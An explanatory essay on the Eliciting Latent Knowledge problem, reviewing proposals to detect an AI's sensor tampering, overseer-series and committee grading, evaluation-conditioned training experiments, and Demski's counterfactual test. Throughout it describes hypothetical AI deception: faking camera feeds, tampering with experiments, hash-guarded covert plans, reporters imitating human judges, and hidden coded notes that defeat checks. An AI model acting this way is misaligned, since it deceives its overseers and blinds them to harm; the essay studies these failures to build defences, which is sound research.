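Even a perfect Predict+ might not be enough. ARC imagines that the AI has secretly built an army of tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with replicas. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of the shell cracking and produce a yolk in time, so no sensor reveals the replacement. A small enough sensor might catch the machines before they had replaced everything, but ARC's more realistic case doesn't need them to be so thorough. In that case, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If the imaginary camera had existed, the AI would have found it and tampered with it too, so the tampered picture may be the correct prediction of what the camera would have shown.

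Both cases rest on the assumption that people see nothing suspicious in a series of actions that builds an army of tiny machines. ARC's worst-case standard allows this assumption.

### Looking again afterwards

The owner could also wait until the plan is over and then investigate. If the reporter says the diamond is in the room, the owner asks a second AI to design an experiment that would prove otherwise, for instance by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that would show the pedestal is empty. This would catch a reporter that simulated someone who had seen only the original evidence. The second AI doesn't need access to the reporter's reasoning, and a person can look at the result.

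An experiment still needs working equipment, and the AI may have tampered with that too. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans that go "into the matrix", in which every sensor receives the data it would have recorded if the AI had never acted, and nothing the AI does afterwards ends the deception. The AI may instead control the machinery that carries out the experiment, or incapacitate the person meant to watch it.

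A builder could insist on using the same sensors and machinery the AI relies on, so that it couldn't corrupt them without impairing itself. ARC gives several reasons this might fail. By then the AI may be acting through other tools or through copies of itself. It could leave the sensors useful to itself but misleading to people, for example by hiding the real information in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video. It might also be willing to lose some of its ability to act in some situations.

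An experiment can also appear to show tampering that never happened. An AI assigned to reveal problems could propose actions that corrupt the camera, then present the corrupted picture as proof of earlier tampering. If it can do this in any room, including one where there was no tampering, the picture proves nothing. Allowing only experiments simple enough for people to understand would prevent this, but a human experimenter would then have to try to outwit a very powerful manipulator.

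The builder next proposes counting steps. Revealing existing tampering should take fewer actions than creating some, so a room is suspicious if a *short* series of actions can make it look wrong. To show how this could fail, ARC supposes that when an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering, undoing it takes *N* steps. A simple attempt that takes 200 steps can then be undone in 10. The quickest way to make something look wrong takes 10 steps in the tampered room but 200 in an untouched room, where it requires a fresh attempt, so the owner can easily tell the two apart.

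The test fails once the old tampering takes longer to undo than a fresh attempt takes to carry out. ARC says this happens after 1,100 steps of tampering, which take 100 steps to undo. That is a slip, because the simple fresh attempt takes 200 steps, and even the shortest attempt the formula allows, with *N* = 0, takes 100. For undoing to take longer than the simple attempt, *N* must exceed 200, so the AI must spend more than 2,100 steps tampering.

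| Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo it | Steps for a simple fresh attempt | Does the tampered room look more suspicious than an untouched one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 200 | Yes |
| 1,100 | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| 2,100 | 200 | 200 | No, they tie |
| 3,100 | 300 | 200 | No |

ARC's point still holds after the correction. The rooms with the most tampering can pass the test, so if the owner throws out every plan that fails it, those are the tampered rooms that remain. (For such a room to look *safer* than an untouched one, as ARC says it would, the old tampering must also stop a quick new attempt from showing. Otherwise the two look equally safe, which is still a problem.) But the example assumes that more tampering always takes longer to undo. If the time levelled off at, say, 150 steps, the test would catch all of it. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for a real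 system, and the answer could differ between kinds of tampering.

### Plans that resemble obvious tampering

If the owner can't detect a finished deception, slightly altered versions of the plan might expose it. Christiano and colleagues observe that once a moving picture replaces the real scene, it could show almost anything, and it looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it so. A plan that fakes the footage has to determine what the camera will show, so a small change to the plan might produce a picture of something impossible, such as a diamond floating above its pedestal. The owner could look at predicted footage for many slightly altered plans and reject the original if some of them ended in visible tampering. Stopping a plan halfway might also help, because an experiment could still work while the AI was taking over the sensors.

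This is the most appealing of the proposals because it can work even if people don't understand the attack and the original deception is flawless. If a reporter calls a plan safe and a near copy of that plan produces a floating diamond, the owner has good reason to doubt the reporter.

It fails if covert plans are brittle, meaning that any small change leads to no tampering at all. ARC's extreme example uses a hash, a short code calculated from a longer piece of data that comes out differently if the data changes. The AI begins by calculating the hash of its next 50,000 actions, and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless the actions match. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have put something absurd on the screen. Instead the device cuts the power, no tampering takes place, and all the plan's near neighbours look innocent. (An owner who understood that device would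 reject the plan at once, so the example also requires people not to recognise it.)

Brittleness could also arise less deliberately. In a chaotic environment, a different action at step 17 might change what is possible at step 140, so a plan's early actions have to prepare for its later ones. A covert plan and its visible counterpart might then share an idea that is obvious to the AI but almost no individual actions. ARC adds that if even a few kinds of tampering are brittle, an owner who rejects all the recognisable kinds may be left with the brittle ones.

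### What could still work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, though it says doing so would be interesting. It doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample. In response to similar ideas submitted to its contest, ARC said it was generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering with the sensors. The owner of an actual vault may be able to prevent it. Researchers can also now test detection methods on models using measurement-tampering benchmarks.

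The proposals rest on two hopes, and ARC grants that both may hold in practice. The first is that when an AI tampers with a sensor, some other sensor or experiment, perhaps designed with another AI's help, will show that something is wrong. The second is that covert tampering will resemble visible tampering, because both exploit the same unknown facts about physics or share some steps.

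## Grading by an overseer stronger than the one the reporter sees

The vault's owner could give the overseer better evidence, through extra sensors and follow-up experiments, or bring in a better overseer to judge the same evidence. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's contest rules, the commenter redbird suggested starting with H₁, an overseer who is easy to fool. If the reporter learns to simulate H₁, the owner punishes it severely and switches to a slightly stronger overseer, H₂, and so on up to H₁₀₀, the best that people can provide. redbird called this a "stupid proposal", but it rests on the reasonable hope that a model that generalises well might learn from the punishments never to deceive anyone.

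In *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, Cotra answered that after a few rounds of stricter grading, the reporter might instead learn to skip the overseers in between and answer as H₁₀₀ would. That also fits all the training data, because nobody can supply data from an overseer better than H₁₀₀. But H₁₀₀ may still not know things that the predictor knows. Cotra allowed that the procedure might produce honesty in practice, though she was somewhat sceptical.

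### A trap for reporters that copy a weak overseer

redbird replied with a more exact version, in which the strong overseer does the grading from the start. The reporter answers one question, whether the diamond is in the room. Every episode has two labels. The reporter sees H₁'s label along with the footage and the actions, but it never sees H₁₀₀'s. ARC lets a builder assume that every training label is correct. redbird keeps that assumption for H₁₀₀ but deliberately chooses episodes in which H₁ is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The rewards are:

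| | Reporter agrees with H₁ | Reporter disagrees with H₁ |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ is right | +1 | −1000 |
| H₁ is wrong | −1000 | +10 |

A reporter that copies H₁ earns 1 point in nine episodes out of ten and loses 1,000 in the tenth, so its average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1000 = −99.1. An honest reporter, if the predictor knows the answer each time, averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The same arithmetic gives the averages for some other reporters:

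| What the reporter does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always contradicts H₁ | −899 |
| Copies H₁ | −99.1 |
| Simulates an overseer who catches half of H₁'s mistakes | −48.6 |
| Answers honestly | 1.9 |
| Simulates H₁₀₀ | 1.9 |

The trap works with few planted mistakes. If H₁ is wrong in a share *p* of episodes, copying H₁ earns 1 − 1001*p* on average, which is negative when H₁ is wrong more than once per 1,001 episodes.

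This resembles the human operator's test, with H₁ as the observer and H₁₀₀ as the operator, but here the reporter sees H₁'s mistaken opinion and earns the most by contradicting it. It is therefore a good trap for reporters that tell people what they already think. The owner would have to vary the mistakes, though. If H₁ were wrong only when someone had put a screen in front of the camera, a reporter could reverse H₁'s label whenever it detected a screen and earn 1.9 without locating the diamond.

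The trap cannot catch a reporter that simulates H₁₀₀. The question has only two answers, so a reporter that disagrees with H₁ when H₁ is wrong agrees with H₁₀₀. The owner therefore rewards the reporter for matching H₁₀₀, and rewards it more when H₁ is wrong. Changing the sizes of the rewards makes no difference, because the honest reporter and the H₁₀₀ simulator give the same answer in every episode.

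### Does it help to hide the strong overseer's labels?

redbird accepted that an H₁₀₀ simulator would get a perfect score, but asked how a reporter could learn to be one without seeing any of H₁₀₀'s labels. Cotra replied that in the worst-case game she can simply suppose that this ability is easier for training to find than honest translation. She pictures a giant barrel of possible reporters. The owner pulls them out at random, throws back any that make a mistake in training, and keeps the first perfect one. If that one happens to simulate H₁₀₀, the owner has failed. Cotra knows that gradient descent doesn't work like this, but she puts the burden on the builder to show that it will not find such a reporter.

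She also pointed out that nobody can show the reporter how to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms, because nobody can see the relevant parts of the predictor. An honest reporter therefore has to learn something its training never demonstrated, as does a reporter that simulates H₁₀₀. If hiding the labels is a reason to doubt that a reporter will learn to simulate H₁₀₀, the lack of example translations is a reason to doubt that it will learn to translate the predictor's knowledge.

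The rewards reveal the labels to the training process. When the reporter answers "yes" and loses 1,000 points, H₁₀₀ must have said "no", and gradient descent uses these rewards to adjust the reporter. Another participant in the discussion concluded from this that the scheme always rewards matching H₁₀₀ and punishes failing to, so it never favours being right over imitating H₁₀₀.

This participant also described how a series of overseers might lead, step by step, to a reporter that simulates H₁₀₀. The reporter first learns to imitate H₂, and fails when H₃ takes over. After a few such failures it starts to anticipate later overseers, perhaps H₅ and then H₁₀. Eventually it needs a rule that will never fail, and imitating H₁₀₀ meets that requirement as well as honesty does. The participant said they would naturally start with this kind of method in the real world, and was frustrated not to have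 found a version that works in ARC's game. But they didn't think the objection needed especially unusual assumptions.

Neither reply shows that training is *likely* to produce an H₁₀₀ simulator. The trap removes the easy option of copying a careless overseer. A dishonest reporter needs a good model of how the best human judges think, which may be much harder to build. Someone who expects honest translation to be fairly simple can reasonably count that as progress.

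redbird had already noticed one clue that the reporter might use. If H₁₀₀ labels every episode correctly, every episode must be easy enough for H₁₀₀, and the reporter could infer from this what kind of reasoning produced the grades. Adding harder episodes would hide the pattern, but H₁₀₀ would get some of them wrong, and under these rewards that is expensive. Suppose that in one episode out of 1,000, a theft fools H₁ and H₁₀₀ alike. The honest reporter says the diamond is gone, disagrees with a label that the owner believes is right, and loses 1,000 points. Its average falls from 1.9 to about 0.9, while the H₁₀₀ simulator still earns 1.9. A penalty large enough to deter deception also punishes honesty severely wherever the strong overseer is mistaken.

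redbird's remedy was to penalise the reporter only when the owner is sure that H₁₀₀ is right. The reporter might then learn where H₁₀₀'s knowledge stops by noticing what it got away with. So redbird added some noise. The owner would sometimes let a known deception pass, and very rarely would punish an honest correction as though it were a lie. redbird saw the irony in deceiving a model in order to teach it not to deceive.

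After Cotra's reply, redbird conceded that ARC could set the rules of its own game and pointed to another of redbird's proposals, "Withhold Material Information". The owner trains a weak predictor on a camera feed that is blurred or shows only part of the room, and a strong predictor on a sharp feed of the whole room. People label the episodes with the strong predictor's help, and the reporter learns to report what the weak predictor believes. redbird argued that this reporter couldn't simulate the people who label its data because it lacks the information they have. ARC's answer to held-out sensors seems to apply here too, since the reporter can guess what the better camera would show.

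### Random graders and committees of experts

To keep the reporter from learning to simulate the grader, the owner can try to make it hard to tell who the grader is. redbird suggested three ways to do this: grading some answers incorrectly at random, choosing a different overseer from the series for each episode, and replacing the single strong overseer with a committee.

Random errors in the grades can't separate the honest reporter from the H₁₀₀ simulator. The two have given the same answers, so if the owner reverses one grade in twenty at random, each loses the same amount on average.

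Choosing overseers at random can make things worse. If the owner picks one of the hundred overseers at random for each episode, and only the best forty would spot a certain theft, the answer "the diamond is safe" matches the grader's judgment 60 per cent of the time. With equal rewards and penalties, a reporter does better by repeating the weaker overseers' mistake than by telling the truth.

The most interesting of the three methods uses committees of experts. redbird imagines 100 relevant kinds of expertise, with one expert in each. For every episode, the owner draws 50 of the experts at random and rewards the reporter for matching their verdict. There are about 10²⁹ possible committees, far too many to simulate, and redbird hoped to prove that a reporter trained this way would be exponentially unlikely to learn to simulate the full panel of 100. redbird admitted that none of the three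 methods is foolproof in the worst case.

A reporter can avoid simulating committees by modelling the 100 experts one at a time and combining their opinions, so the number of possible committees doesn't determine how much work it has to do. This takes roughly a hundred times the work of modelling one expert, or less if the experts share knowledge. The reporter doesn't know which 50 experts the owner has drawn, but it can give the answer that most committees would accept.

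To make this concrete, suppose a committee declares the diamond missing if at least one member recognises how the thief took it. The chance that a random committee includes such a member rises quickly with the number of experts who know the trick:

| Experts out of 100 who would recognise the trick | Chance that a committee of 50 declares the diamond missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
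| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

Suppose a dishonest reporter says the diamond is missing whenever any of the 100 experts would understand the theft. In every row except the top one, it gives the same answer as the honest reporter and receives the same grades. If no one on a committee understands the theft, both lose points. In the top row, where none of the 100 experts understands the theft, every committee marks the honest reporter wrong and the dishonest one right. Drawing committees at random therefore adds some chance variation to the grades but doesn't favour honesty in any row.

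A proof of the kind redbird wanted would have to rule out this shortcut as well as the reporter that works through every committee. That is difficult under the Alignment Research Center's rules, which let the breaker assume that honest translation takes arbitrarily more computation than simulating a person. Even if simulation took a hundred times as much computation, it would still take less than honest translation. The rules do leave room for a trick that generates questions that are hard for a simulator to answer. Outside the game, simulation and honest translation could take fairly similar amounts of computation, and then a factor of a hundred might be enough to decide which reporter training finds. That seems to be the best case for committees, but it depends on how much computation each takes, which nobody has compared.

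### Continuing a series of better overseers

Many people suggested to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that a reporter trained on better and better overseers might keep improving beyond the last of them. ARC writes H(*n*) for the *n*th overseer in a series whose judgements become correct when *n* is large enough. The early overseers might be people who judge quickly, and the later ones people who have had longer to investigate, perhaps with AI assistants. The owner collects labels from H(1), H(2), ..., H(*N*) and hopes that the reporter will generalise to the truth, or at least to H(*K*) for some *K* far larger than *N*.

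Suppose first that the labels don't say which overseer gave them. ARC objects that the reporter may learn to simulate H(*M*), an overseer somewhat better than any the owner has. If simulating H(*M*) is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, nothing in the training favours translation. H(*M*) might know more of the camera's flaws than the owner's best overseer does, but the AI could still use a flaw that neither has thought of. The reporter would still be useful, since it would catch tampering that the owner's best overseer misses, but it would not be honest, and the owner could not know where its understanding ended.

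The owner can try to prevent this by marking each label with its overseer's number, *n*, and including the weaker overseers' mistakes. A reporter that always answers as H(*M*) then does badly, because it doesn't reproduce H(3)'s mistakes on the episodes marked 3. To do well, the reporter has to learn how the answers change with *n*. Once it has, the owner asks for the answer at a very large *n*.

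ARC expects trouble at that last step, because the simplest way to do well at every *n* in the data may be to model how the data was produced, including which people the owner hired, how long they had and what tools they used. If the owner has only 100 overseers and asks for number 1,000,000, a reporter that works this way might treat a typing error as the most likely explanation and answer as H(100) would. ARC had raised the same difficulty about descriptions of sensors that nobody had built.

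In the contest discussion, the commenter simeon_c had proposed something close to the numbered series. The owner would train a model to predict what a benevolent person would say, given that person's information and capacity to process it, and would then ask about a person with far more of both. Cotra agreed that the key question was how such a model would behave on problems that no person can solve. simeon_c thought the owner could reduce how far the model had to generalise by including some judges far beyond human ability in the training data. This was possible because some narrow algorithms are much better than people at particular tasks, and people can often check a solution that they couldn't have found. The owner would pay for such a dataset only once. simeon_c acknowledged that the idea probably still needed some optimism about generalisation.

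### Training a model on descriptions of its evaluators

Harris and colleagues tried a version of the numbered series on language models in August 2026. In Evaluation-Conditioned Training, the developer adds to each training example a plain-language description of the answer's judge, including the judge's weaknesses. When the model is deployed, the developer describes an ideal judge instead. The developer hopes the model will attribute the flaws in its training to the judges who had them, and stop reproducing those flaws when the description changes. Harris and colleagues present the method partly as an approach to ELK, because describing an ideal judge is meant to draw out what the model already knows.

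Their first experiment dealt with political bias. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer 3,240 pairs of prompts from the points of view of four imaginary editors, two progressive and two conservative, each either strong or moderate. They then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One was trained on the answers alone, one on the answers with the correct description of the editor, and one on the answers with descriptions shuffled at random, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference. For the test, they described the evaluator as "UNBIASED", a label absent from training, and gave the model 1,350 new pairs of prompts asking for opposite sides of an issue. Another Claude model judged whether it had treated the two sides alike.

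The second experiment tested flattery. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer, which was wrong half the time, and had to say whether the answer was correct. Each prompt could include a line giving the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for approving one. The percentage indicated the value of *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Harris and colleagues trained the model on percentages from 33 to 100 and tested it at 0. They trained nine copies of the model in each of the three ways, changing only the random seed.

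| | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: even-handed | 49.8% | 49.4% | **64.8%** | 82.0% |
| Politics: refused to answer | 3.8% | 3.5% | **0.5%** | 8.7% |
| Addition: approved a wrong answer | 47.9% | 47.6% | **21.6%** | 47.4% |
| Addition: accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | **73.8%** | 52.6% |

Correct descriptions helped in both experiments and shuffled ones didn't, so the models were using the descriptions' meaning. In the political test, the method recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. The original model was still much more even-handed when given the same unbiased instruction, though it refused more often. Harris and colleagues treat the political scores as evidence only of the effect's direction, because the model that graded the answers is closely related to the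 one that wrote the training data.

In the addition experiment, six of the nine copies learned to follow the description and the other three kept flattering the user, so the averages don't show how much the results varied. The wrong-approval figures seem to be shares of all answers rather than of wrong answers, because in the original model they account for every error. Only about half the users' answers were wrong, so the models trained without descriptions must have approved nearly all of the wrong answers, and the models trained with correct descriptions still approved more than two in five.

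### Does this answer ARC's objection?

Harris and colleagues discuss ARC's worry in their own terms. A model might use the description of an evaluator to look up the real people and programs that graded it, and ignore any description that fits none of them. Or it might treat the description as a source of truth about the evaluator. They expect it to do some of both, because a model gains by learning whatever it can about its evaluator, and a description that is little help in looking up the real graders should be no less useful as a source of truth. They are uncertain about this and want more research on it.

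The experiments are modest evidence against ARC's prediction, since neither model ignored a description just for being new. But both tests were much easier than the one ARC had in mind. An unbiased editor lies between the progressive and conservative editors in the training data, so the model only had to find a midpoint, whereas the owner in ARC's scenario needs the model to extrapolate beyond the best overseer available.

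The suggestibility scale runs past its training range, from 33 per cent down to 0, but the right behaviour doesn't change. Rejecting a wrong sum earns more reward than approving it whenever *s* is below 1, which corresponds to any figure below 67 per cent. About half the training prompts therefore rewarded the honest answer, and at 0 per cent the model only had to keep giving it. For the comparison models, which didn't see the percentages, honesty and flattery earned the same reward on average, so training gave them no reason to prefer either. Harris and colleagues also checked the models every 50 steps at a suggestibility of about 17 per cent, inside the range they had kept out of training, to choose which saved version to keep. The vault's owner couldn't do that, because it requires knowing the right answers under an overseer who isn't in the data.

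The models also had nothing to translate, since Qwen could already add one-digit numbers and Llama already knew how to write an even-handed answer. Small models like these may be unlikely to reason about who produced their training data and whether a described evaluator could exist. ARC's objection concerns a model that understands the world well enough to reason this way, so success with a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

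Harris and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. They argue that it's easier to describe accurately how one gives feedback than to give feedback that accurately reflects what one wants, and that even a partial improvement would help if early AI systems are going to do research on controlling later ones. These are sensible reasons to use the method alongside others.

ARC worries about mistakes that every overseer in the training data would make. But the four editors erred in opposite directions, and the less suggestible evaluators already rewarded correct sums, so a model could learn the right behaviour from the training examples. For a closer test of ARC's objection, researchers could train a model on judges of increasing skill who all miss the same kind of fault, then describe to it a judge who misses nothing and see whether it reports the fault.

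## Questions about altered scenarios whose truth the questioner has set

If every overseer in a series misses the same kind of theft, nobody can correctly label the episodes that contain it. In *ELK Thought Dump*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2022) proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to work out what happened. The questioner chooses a fact, such as the theft of the diamond, and has the predictor's internal state altered so that the fact is true in that state. The reporter then answers questions about the altered state. The Alignment Research Center gave the proposal a prize, and it was the only winning entry of its kind.

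The proposal builds on the observation that the predictor computes the predicted footage last, and an honest reporter should get its information about the diamond from earlier, or "upstream", in the computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that rely on late parts of the computation. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a person is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but it may not yet be clear whether the robber will take it. A dishonest reporter can then rely on an earlier part of the computation than an honest one. Demski's test changes what is upstream and checks how the reporter's answers change.

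### How the test works

In the version that the Alignment Research Center describes, a person first questions the reporter about an ordinary episode. The person then picks a question *Q* and a different answer *A*, for example "What if the answer to 'Is the diamond in the room?' had been 'no'?" (A computer could also pick the change at random.) The next step is to find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer. If *R*(*Q*, *z*) stands for the reporter's answer when the predictor's state is *z*, the search looks for the new state *z′* that minimises

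distance(*z*, *z′*), subject to *R*(*Q*, *z′*) = *A*.

The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the change. The reporter then answers other questions about the result, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

The change has to be small because a theft affects only some things. It empties the pedestal and fills the thief's bag, but it doesn't change that morning's weather or the name of the guard on duty. Ideally, the search changes only whether the theft happens, and the predictor works out the effects.

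Demski adds a rule that the reporter may help make the change but is not told about it when answering questions. It must answer each question separately by examining the predictor, with no memory of earlier questions or of what it did to the state.

### A theft that leaves the footage unchanged

Suppose the questioner takes an episode in which the diamond is plainly safe and asks for an altered version in which a thief has taken it but the video looks the same. A human operator could stage such a theft only by a method people can devise. Here the questioner specifies the outcome, and the method comes from the predictor's knowledge. It might involve the undiscovered fact about transistors that defeated the human operator. The questioner wouldn't understand the attack, but would still know the diamond was gone.

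In the predictor's state, the change moves the diamond into the thief's bag and adds whatever keeps the footage the same, such as a false camera feed. The honest reporter then answers that the diamond is in the bag.

The human simulator's answer depends only on the footage and the actions. If these stay the same, changing the rest of the predictor's state cannot change the answer to "no". A search for a change that does so will fail, which is already suspicious.

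A more capable simulator might understand the predictor well enough to put a real theft into the predictor's state on request. After its memory is reset, the simulator goes back to imagining a person who has watched an ordinary video and, unlike the questioner, doesn't know about the theft.

| Question about the altered episode | Honest reporter | Human simulator | What the questioner knows |
|---|---|---|---|
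| Is the diamond in the room? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the diamond in the thief's bag? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the camera showing the real room? | No | Yes | No |

In ARC's version, only the questions after the first can expose a simulator, because the search accepts only changes that already produce the requested answer to the first. For example, if the questioner doesn't require identical footage, the easiest way to get a "no" from the simulator may be to erase the diamond from the predicted video. Someone watching would then see the diamond vanish with nobody near the pedestal, and the simulator's explanation of where it went would probably sound strange.

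Judging answers by their plausibility can also penalise an honest reporter. Suppose the questioner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that lifting the diamond sets off an alarm, but the predictor has correctly modelled the alarm as disconnected. The honest reporter then describes a silent theft. Demski suggests averaging the penalty over the causal stories that people consider possible, so the honest answer would receive 70 per cent of the full penalty and the false answer that the alarm sounds would receive 30 per cent. Over many questions, a reporter whose answers fit only theories that people find improbable is probably a bad one. But this method is weakest where the predictor models causes much more accurately than people do, which is also where the owner most needs the reporter.

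The questioner's advantage also depends on the change having the effect they asked for. The search checks this using the answers of the same reporter being tested, and both of ARC's main counterexamples rely on this weakness.

### Facts with no fixed place

The change is easiest to make when each answer depends on a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables. The Alignment Research Center doubts that answers can depend on such a set in general. It imagines a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A fact's position on the list could depend on which other facts the predictor detected first, or on details so minor that the position is practically random.

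In such a predictor, the smallest change might be to insert "not" into the sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal". Recomputing would correct the conclusions the predictor drew from that sentence, but not the sentences that led to it, such as "the thief left with an empty bag". The altered state would contradict itself, and even an honest reporter would give inconsistent answers. To avoid this, someone would have to find and rewrite every related claim, which requires much of the understanding the owner hoped to get from the reporter.

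A related problem arises if the reporter is a neural network. Tiny, meaningless changes to the input can often flip a network's answer, and a search for the smallest change may find one that does only that. The honest reporter would then say "no" even though the predictor's picture of the room contained no theft.

### A message from the reporter to itself

Demski described the second counterexample in the original post. A bad reporter can ignore nearly all of the predictor and use one section of its state as a notepad. When someone asks for a theft to be added to the scenario, the reporter writes "the diamond has gone" there in code. After the reset, it reads the note and simulates a person who knows about the theft. The questioner loses the advantage because the reporter no longer needs to remember the change.

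In its version, ARC calls the notepad the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person in the usual way. If it looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a description of an imaginary scenario and simulates a person answering questions about that scenario. Writing the note can be a much smaller change than arranging a convincing theft, so the search for the smallest change finds the note. The reporter's later answers are also consistent with one another, because they all come from one coherent human picture of a theft.

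The scheme rewards any reporter that turns a small change into a consistent story, and a code that does this needs only a few values. With 20 on/off values, a reporter can distinguish 2²⁰ scenarios, or just over a million.

### Getting rid of the message

Demski noticed that this reporter reads the same place whatever the question, which is suspicious because an honest reporter looks in different places for the diamond and the thief. Penalizing this would catch the simplest version, but a reporter that scattered its notes through the state, or moved them between episodes, would be harder to catch.

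The builder could instead add small random changes, or noise, to the whole altered state before the questioning starts. They would do this many times, and penalise the reporter if noise upset its answers about the altered episode much more often than its answers about an ordinary one. This should destroy a delicate message. The obvious defence is to write the message several times. As an illustration, suppose the message takes 20 on/off values, the noise flips each value with a probability of 10 per cent, and the reporter takes a majority vote among the copies:

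| Copies of the message | Values the reporter has to set | Chance that the whole message survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12% |
| 3 | 60 | 57% |
| 5 | 100 | 84% |
| 9 | 180 | 98% |

Noise can also hurt the honest reporter more than the simulator. If the random changes alter what the predictor believes about the room, an honest reporter's answers change too, while a simulator that can still read its message keeps giving the same answers.

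The builder can then limit how many values the reporter may set. On its own, this favours the coded message because a single copy is so short, but the limit works better when combined with noise. If a real theft requires setting 50 values and the limit is 50, the simulator has room for only two copies of the message. Two are no more reliable than one, since the reporter can't tell which is right when they disagree, and the message usually fails. A limit also discourages another trick, in which the reporter makes large changes that show the theft on camera so that a simulated person would notice it.

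But the limit must be large enough to allow the honest change. If the predictor spreads its facts so widely that a real theft requires setting 5,000 values, nine copies of the message easily fit within the limit. Noise and a size limit therefore deal with coded messages only when the first counterexample doesn't apply.

The builder can guard against coded messages by having one reporter alter the scenario and a second, separately trained reporter, which doesn't know the first one's code, answer the questions. But a wrong answer doesn't reveal which reporter is at fault. If the first leaves a coded note instead of depicting a real theft, an honest second reporter will truthfully say that the diamond is still there, and the pair will fail. The builder therefore has to penalise both and rely on honest reporters failing less often over many pairings.

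Suppose a third of the reporters are honest, a third are simulators that make real changes, and a third are simulators that only leave notes, each using its own code. If the builder pairs them at random and gives them each role equally often, the penalties favour honesty, because honest reporters end up in a failing pair half the time, simulators that make real changes five times in six, and simulators that only leave notes every time.

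That reverses if the note-writers share a code, perhaps because similar training led them to the same one, or if they can break each other's codes. If there were nine note-writers for every honest reporter, and the note-writers all used one code, the honest reporters would fail 90 per cent of the time and the note-writers 10 per cent, so the builder would be training honesty out. The method needs reporters that differ in their codes and a reasonable number of honest ones to start with.

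The last repair uses compression, which Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and an entrant known only as "P" had proposed to ARC as a separate test. Another model reduces the predictor's state to a short summary that is good enough to answer questions but not to reconstruct the footage. A human simulator then lacks the evidence to work out what a person would believe. In the combined method, one reporter makes the change in the full state, the compressor summarises the result, and a second reporter answers from the summary. A stray note is useless for ordinary questions, so the compressor should discard it.

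The message can survive if the first reporter hides it in details that the summary has to keep. Since the builder penalises both reporters together when they fail, training also rewards them for finding such details. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a counterexample to compression itself. The compressor could simulate a person, list the answers the person might give, and encode only those. The summary would be excellent, because it would leave out everything that means nothing to people, but it would contain all of the person's mistakes. ARC isn't sure that a model could do this with a realistic amount of computation, because the simplest method is to go through every possible world. It grants that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder, and expects that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

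The builder could also change the predictor's inputs, such as the early footage or the actions, instead of directly changing its state, and then run it again. The predictor would reach the new state by its normal process, with no separate notepad to write on. However, the change might need to be larger, and this method could produce only scenarios that some input leads to. A reporter that helped choose the actions might also hide its message in the unimportant ones.

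All these repairs assume that the test is part of training, which rewards a reporter for learning to pass. The owner could instead save the test for a final inspection and discard any reporter that failed. This seems the most promising way to use the proposal, because training without the test would do little to reward a simulator for developing a code. As with the hidden-sensor alarm, an owner who kept retraining until a reporter passed would gradually lose this benefit.

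### Matching consequences

The proposal rests on Demski's account of what makes a translation correct, which starts from the problem that nobody can compare a belief directly with reality. If Alice wants to know whether Bob's beliefs are true, she can only compare them with her own, which requires a common language. For example, two people facing opposite ways can agree on which direction is "west" but not on which is "left". The predictor has learned only to forecast its own sensors, so its training gives it no language that others share.

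Under Demski's test for a translation, which he calls counterfactual correspondence, a change in one picture should have consequences that match those of the corresponding change in the other. A computer model of a hurricane represents the real storm in this sense if raising the air pressure at one point in the model has much the same effects as raising it there in the storm. The order of a predictor's computation needn't follow the order of events, because a predictor can also reason backwards, for example by inferring yesterday's weather from today's damage. Looking for a part of the computation that behaves like a hurricane may therefore fail to find the predictor's idea of one. So the test has to compare what the predictor *believes* would follow from a change with what people believe would follow. Finding out what the predictor believes requires a translator, which is why the reporter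 must make changes as well as answer questions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise version of this condition. Let *L* be a detailed system, such as a neural network, and *H* a simpler model of it. Let τ translate states of *L* into states of *H*, and let ω translate changes to *L* into changes to *H*. The translation is exact if, for every permitted change *i*,

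τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same state as translating the change first and running the simpler model. One of their examples is a small network that computes whether two pairs of inputs both match or both fail to match. The simpler model has a variable for "the first pair matches", which corresponds to two of the network's units having equal values. If someone forces those units to be equal, the network must give the answer that the simpler model gives when someone sets that variable to true.

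The condition is too easy to satisfy if any translation is allowed. Philosophers noticed decades ago that a loose enough mapping makes almost any physical object count as running almost any computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for neural networks. Under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm, including the effects of changes. The researchers also trained such translations for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The algorithm they tested picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When they copied parts of a model's state from one sentence into its processing of another, the output always changed as the algorithm predicted.

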